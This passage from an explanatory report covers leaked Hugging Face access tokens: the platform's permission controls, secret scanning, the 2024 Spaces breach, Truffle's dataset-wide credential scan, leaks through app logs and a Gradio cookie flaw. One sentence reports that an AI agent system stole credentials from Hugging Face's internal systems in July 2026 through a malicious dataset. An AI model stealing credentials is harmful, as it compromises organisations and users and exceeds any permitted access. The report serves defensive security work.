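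| Stage | Control | Date | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a token | Fine-grained tokens | the default by May 2024 | all users |
| Using it in an organization | Administrator approval | new in August 2024 | organizations on paid plans |
| Publishing from an automated system | Short-lived tokens instead of a stored one | June 2026 | users of GitHub, GitLab and similar systems |
| Uploading files to the Hub | Scan for secrets, with an email to the user | by August 2024 | all users |
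| Uploading files to the Hub | Automatic revocation of Hugging Face tokens | by 2026 | Enterprise organizations |
| Uploading files to GitHub | Detection of Hugging Face user tokens | January 2025 | all public repositories |
| Cancelling a leaked token | Open revocation address | by August 2026 | anyone who has a copy of the token |

An engineer with write access to a whole organization can create a fine-grained token for reading a single model, so a stranger who finds the token can read only that model. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for all production use. It also recommends a separate token for each program, so that the owner can revoke one without breaking the other programs.

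A fine-grained token can still grant broad access. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (July 14, 2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions ranging from "Read-Only" to "Full Access". The presets make both narrow and broad tokens easier to create, since users no longer have to go through the individual permissions.

According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators of organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans can block all of the older read and write tokens, or require approval for every fine-grained token. Until an administrator approves a new token, any attempt to use it to access the organization's resources returns an error. Under either policy, the kind of token that Lasso used to create a repository in Meta's organization would have failed. Tokens that administrators create for themselves need no approval, although these can do the most damage.

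Companies often publish models from automated systems that run whenever a developer changes the code. These systems used to need a stored token, which somebody could copy or paste into the wrong file. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) explains how, since June 8, 2026, they can publish without a stored token. At the start of each run, GitHub or GitLab confirms the job's identity, and the Hub then issues a short-lived token. An attacker who took over the automated system could still publish, as happened to LiteLLM.

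Four days later, Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced service accounts for Enterprise organizations. These accounts belong to the organization, so a program keeps working when the employee who set it up leaves. The old organization tokens had the same advantage, but service accounts accept only fine-grained tokens.

If a user does upload a token to the Hub, TruffleHog, an open-source scanner from Truffle Security, may catch it. The scanning was running for all users by August 2024, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024). Leon writes in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* that TruffleHog checks each new or changed file, and that Hugging Face emails the user about any secret it verifies. Verifying a secret means trying it with the company that issued it.

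The test reduces false alarms but can miss a working secret if, for example, the network fails during the test. Users can also switch off the emails, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. That page calls hard-coding the most common way to expose secrets, though the company's own sample code still hard-codes them.

In January 2025, 14 months after Lasso's search, GitHub added Hugging Face user tokens to the secrets it looks for, according to its *Secret scanning expands default pattern support*. *Supported secret scanning patterns* states that the scanning is free and automatic on public repositories. A related feature, push protection, blocks an upload that contains a recognized secret before the file goes public, though the contributor can override the block. *About secret scanning patterns*, which covers the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers, lists Hugging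 Face user tokens under both features.

GitHub extended push protection to Hugging Face's organization tokens in October 2025 (*Secret Protection expands default pattern support*, 2025). This had little benefit because Hugging Face had removed those tokens in 2024.

The most useful addition for anyone in Lasso's position is a web address where anyone can cancel someone else's token. The sender needs only the token, not an account or any rights over the owner's organization. Hugging Face cancels every valid token it receives this way and emails the owner. It accepts many tokens at once, so a scanning program can submit all its findings together. The address returns the same reply whether or not a token exists, so attackers cannot use it to test stolen strings.

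Someone could misuse the address to break a stranger's program, but only if they had that person's working token, which they could use to do more harm.

An administrator who finds a leaked token should use this address too. The Enterprise plan's revocation button only blocks the token from the administrator's organization, so the token still works everywhere else its owner has access.

### The 2024 breach of Spaces secrets

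Spaces are apps that users host on the Hub, often to demonstrate a model. An app that needs a token or password can read it from a protected setting called a secret. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* notes that Hugging Face encourages developers to keep tokens in secrets to avoid hard-coding them.

On May 31, 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorized access to Spaces and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets stored there. It revoked Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners, according to the statement quoted by Bitdefender. It advised users to replace any other keys, since it could cancel only its own tokens. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reported that the number of affected users was unclear.

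Developers who lost tokens in this breach had followed the standard advice to keep tokens out of their code. That protects a token from people who read the code, but not from someone who breaks into the place that stores it. The token's permissions then limit what the intruder can do.

In *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*, Kovacs quotes Hugging Face's statement that it had completely removed organization tokens, which Lasso had found could still read private repositories. The company also planned to retire the "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones could.

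By August 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face had not retired its classic read and write tokens, and its documentation still offered them beside fine-grained ones. A classic write token that leaks today is as dangerous as those Lasso found, except in organizations that have banned classic tokens. Retiring them would help less now than in 2024, because a user in a hurry can choose "Full Access" instead.

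In July 2026 an AI agent system stole credentials from Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the theft to a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, not to tokens that users had published.

### Tokens in public datasets

Truffle Security set out to download every public dataset on the Hub and search it with TruffleHog. It unpacked compressed files and searched every branch of each repository, covering 187 million files. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the search found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. They included database passwords, cloud service keys and tokens for many websites.

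Ayrey writes that Truffle scanned every public dataset, but the scan "finished cleanly" for only about 670,000 of the roughly 815,000 repositories, so the true total is probably higher. The affected datasets make up less than 1% of those on the Hub, but they include some of the best-known collections of training data.

Of the 787 Hugging Face tokens, a small part of the total, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organization. Truffle traced 63 to owners who had leaked them in their own datasets. One of these owners, the head of product at an AI infrastructure startup, left a write token in a test dataset that the company had published. About 700 other tokens belonged to people who had nothing to do with the dataset that exposed them.

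Those 700 show how widely a token can spread after a single mistake. Suppose a developer hard-codes one in a script on GitHub. A project that collects public code for training language models copies the script into a dataset and publishes it on the Hub. Other people download the dataset, remove duplicates or pick out one programming language, and publish the result as a new dataset. If the developer deletes the script a year later, the token still works and remains in all of these datasets.

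Across all types of credential, Truffle found 44% in more than one dataset and 19,380 in ten or more. Nearly all of the most-copied ones had passed through a few large collections, such as The Stack (public code) and Common Crawl (archived web pages). The Stack and its derivatives alone contained 51,571 different working credentials. In the most extreme case, somebody pasted a key for Infura, a blockchain service, into a ChatGPT conversation. That conversation ended up in a public collection of chats, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets.

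Revoking that key at its source would stop every copy from working, though the text would remain in the datasets. Ayrey explains this himself later on, but his earlier claim that revoking it "does nothing about the other 1,130 copies" is misleading. A secret that has been copied is almost impossible to delete, but revoking it takes one step however many copies exist.

Automatic revocation hasn't eliminated leaked Hugging Face tokens. The company scans each upload and can cancel its own tokens at once, but it cancels them automatically only for Enterprise organizations. A student or small laboratory that uploads its own token gets an email instead. If the token was copied from someone else, the email goes to the person who uploaded the dataset, who usually doesn't know the token's owner and until recently couldn't cancel the token for them. Somebody who republishes The Stack might learn of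 tens of thousands of strangers' secrets this way.

The scan may also have missed datasets that were already on the Hub when scanning began, since Leon describes it as running on new and modified files. Ayrey puts much of the blame on people who received a warning and did nothing, though he gives no figure beyond saying that the rate of action is "well short of 100%".

Truffle was more careful with other people's credentials than Lasso, which had created a repository at Meta and downloaded a private model from Microsoft. Truffle confirmed that each credential worked and, for some, looked up figures such as the size of a database. Ayrey states that the team read no stored data, downloaded no files through the credentials and changed nothing. Truffle also withheld the names of the owners and the datasets. It still reported how many tokens had write access, so Lasso could probably have made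 its main point without creating the repository or downloading the model.

The restraint makes some of Truffle's claims harder to judge. Ayrey estimates that one secret gave access to 393 GB of personal data on roughly 3.7% of the world's population. He leaves the details for a later post, and it is unclear how anyone could count the people without looking at the data.

Lasso had written to every owner it could identify. That was impractical for Truffle, which had 221,303 credentials to report, so it contacted the owners affected by the worst leaks and asked the issuing companies to revoke the rest in bulk.

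### Leaks from running apps

Searching files misses tokens that leak while a program is running. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face and the similar platforms Replicate and ModelScope, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Their software found thousands that leaked credentials.

In 936 apps, the developers had stored their secrets in the protected settings, as the platform instructed, but the apps may have leaked them through their logs. A log records what a program prints, including error messages. If the program prints its settings when it starts, the token appears in the log, which some platforms let any visitor read. Gu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of the leaks. The 936 are suspected cases, however, and the researchers present their software as a way to narrow down what people need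 to check.

Users can also duplicate an app along with its code, so a hard-coded token can spread from app to app, as it can from dataset to dataset.

A token can leak even when the developer has made no mistake. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a flaw in Gradio, a popular toolkit for building such apps. When a developer ran an app with a Hugging Face login button on a server outside Spaces, Gradio turned on a mock login page. Anyone who visited that page received the developer's Hugging Face token in a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the visitor's browser. Gradio signed the cookie with the same fixed secret everywhere, and the visitor could easily decode the contents. No secret scanner would have found these tokens, because they were never in a public file. Version 6.6.0 fixed the flaw.

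### Why the counts don't show a trend

Lasso found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens in 2023 and Truffle found 787 in 2026. The two searched different places, so the lower count does not show that the problem had halved. Lasso used the search boxes of GitHub and the Hub. Truffle read the full contents of datasets on the Hub and did not search models, Spaces or GitHub itself, although some of the datasets contain code from GitHub. Gu and colleagues looked only at apps, on three platforms, and counted secrets of every kind.

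The Hub also grew in the meantime, from about 250,000 datasets to more than 800,000. Truffle's count includes old leaks as well as recent ones, since collections of training data contain a lot of old code. A token it found in 2026 could have leaked several years earlier.

To measure a trend in exposed tokens, somebody would have to repeat the same search under the same conditions. Lasso's 676 GitHub searches would be a good candidate, because anyone with an account can run them. GitHub's detection of Hugging Face tokens has probably reduced the number exposed there, but none of these studies tests that.

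### Handling a leaked token

The first step after a token leaks is to cancel it, and removing it from the file can wait. Most people's instinct is to remove it first, because the visible text is embarrassing and it is easy to forget that the token still works. The LiteLLM team removed its leaked key from the file but never cancelled it.

Warnings are a weak safeguard, as Tenable's experience with the privileged token it found in 2025 shows. *LLaVA-NeXT HuggingFace Token Disclosure* (Tenable, 2025) identifies the project as LLaVA-NeXT, which develops models that process images and text, and the three affected organizations as llms-lab, LongVa and Evo-LMM. The problem was still unsolved after five messages and 57 days.

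Tenable's timeline lists no message to Hugging Face, which could have cancelled the token without the maintainers' help. Today Tenable could cancel the token itself through the open revocation address. This is better than anything available to Lasso, but someone still has to find the token, know about the address and use it before an attacker finds the token.

Hugging Face could close much of the remaining gap by extending automatic revocation to every account. Lanyado had proposed two remedies, revocation and notification, and Hugging Face has chosen notification for most users. The risk of breaking people's programs no longer justifies that choice, because Hugging Face now lets anyone with a copy of a token cancel it without warning. It is hard to see why Hugging Face shouldn't also revoke the working tokens its own scanner finds in public files.

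Narrow permissions have an advantage over all these measures because they limit the damage even before anyone notices the leak. They would have helped in the Spaces breach, where the tokens were not in public code, and they help when a token is already in many datasets. If the LLaVA-NeXT token had only allowed downloading one model, its publication would have done little harm, and Tenable would have had no reason to tell users to distrust everything from three organizations.
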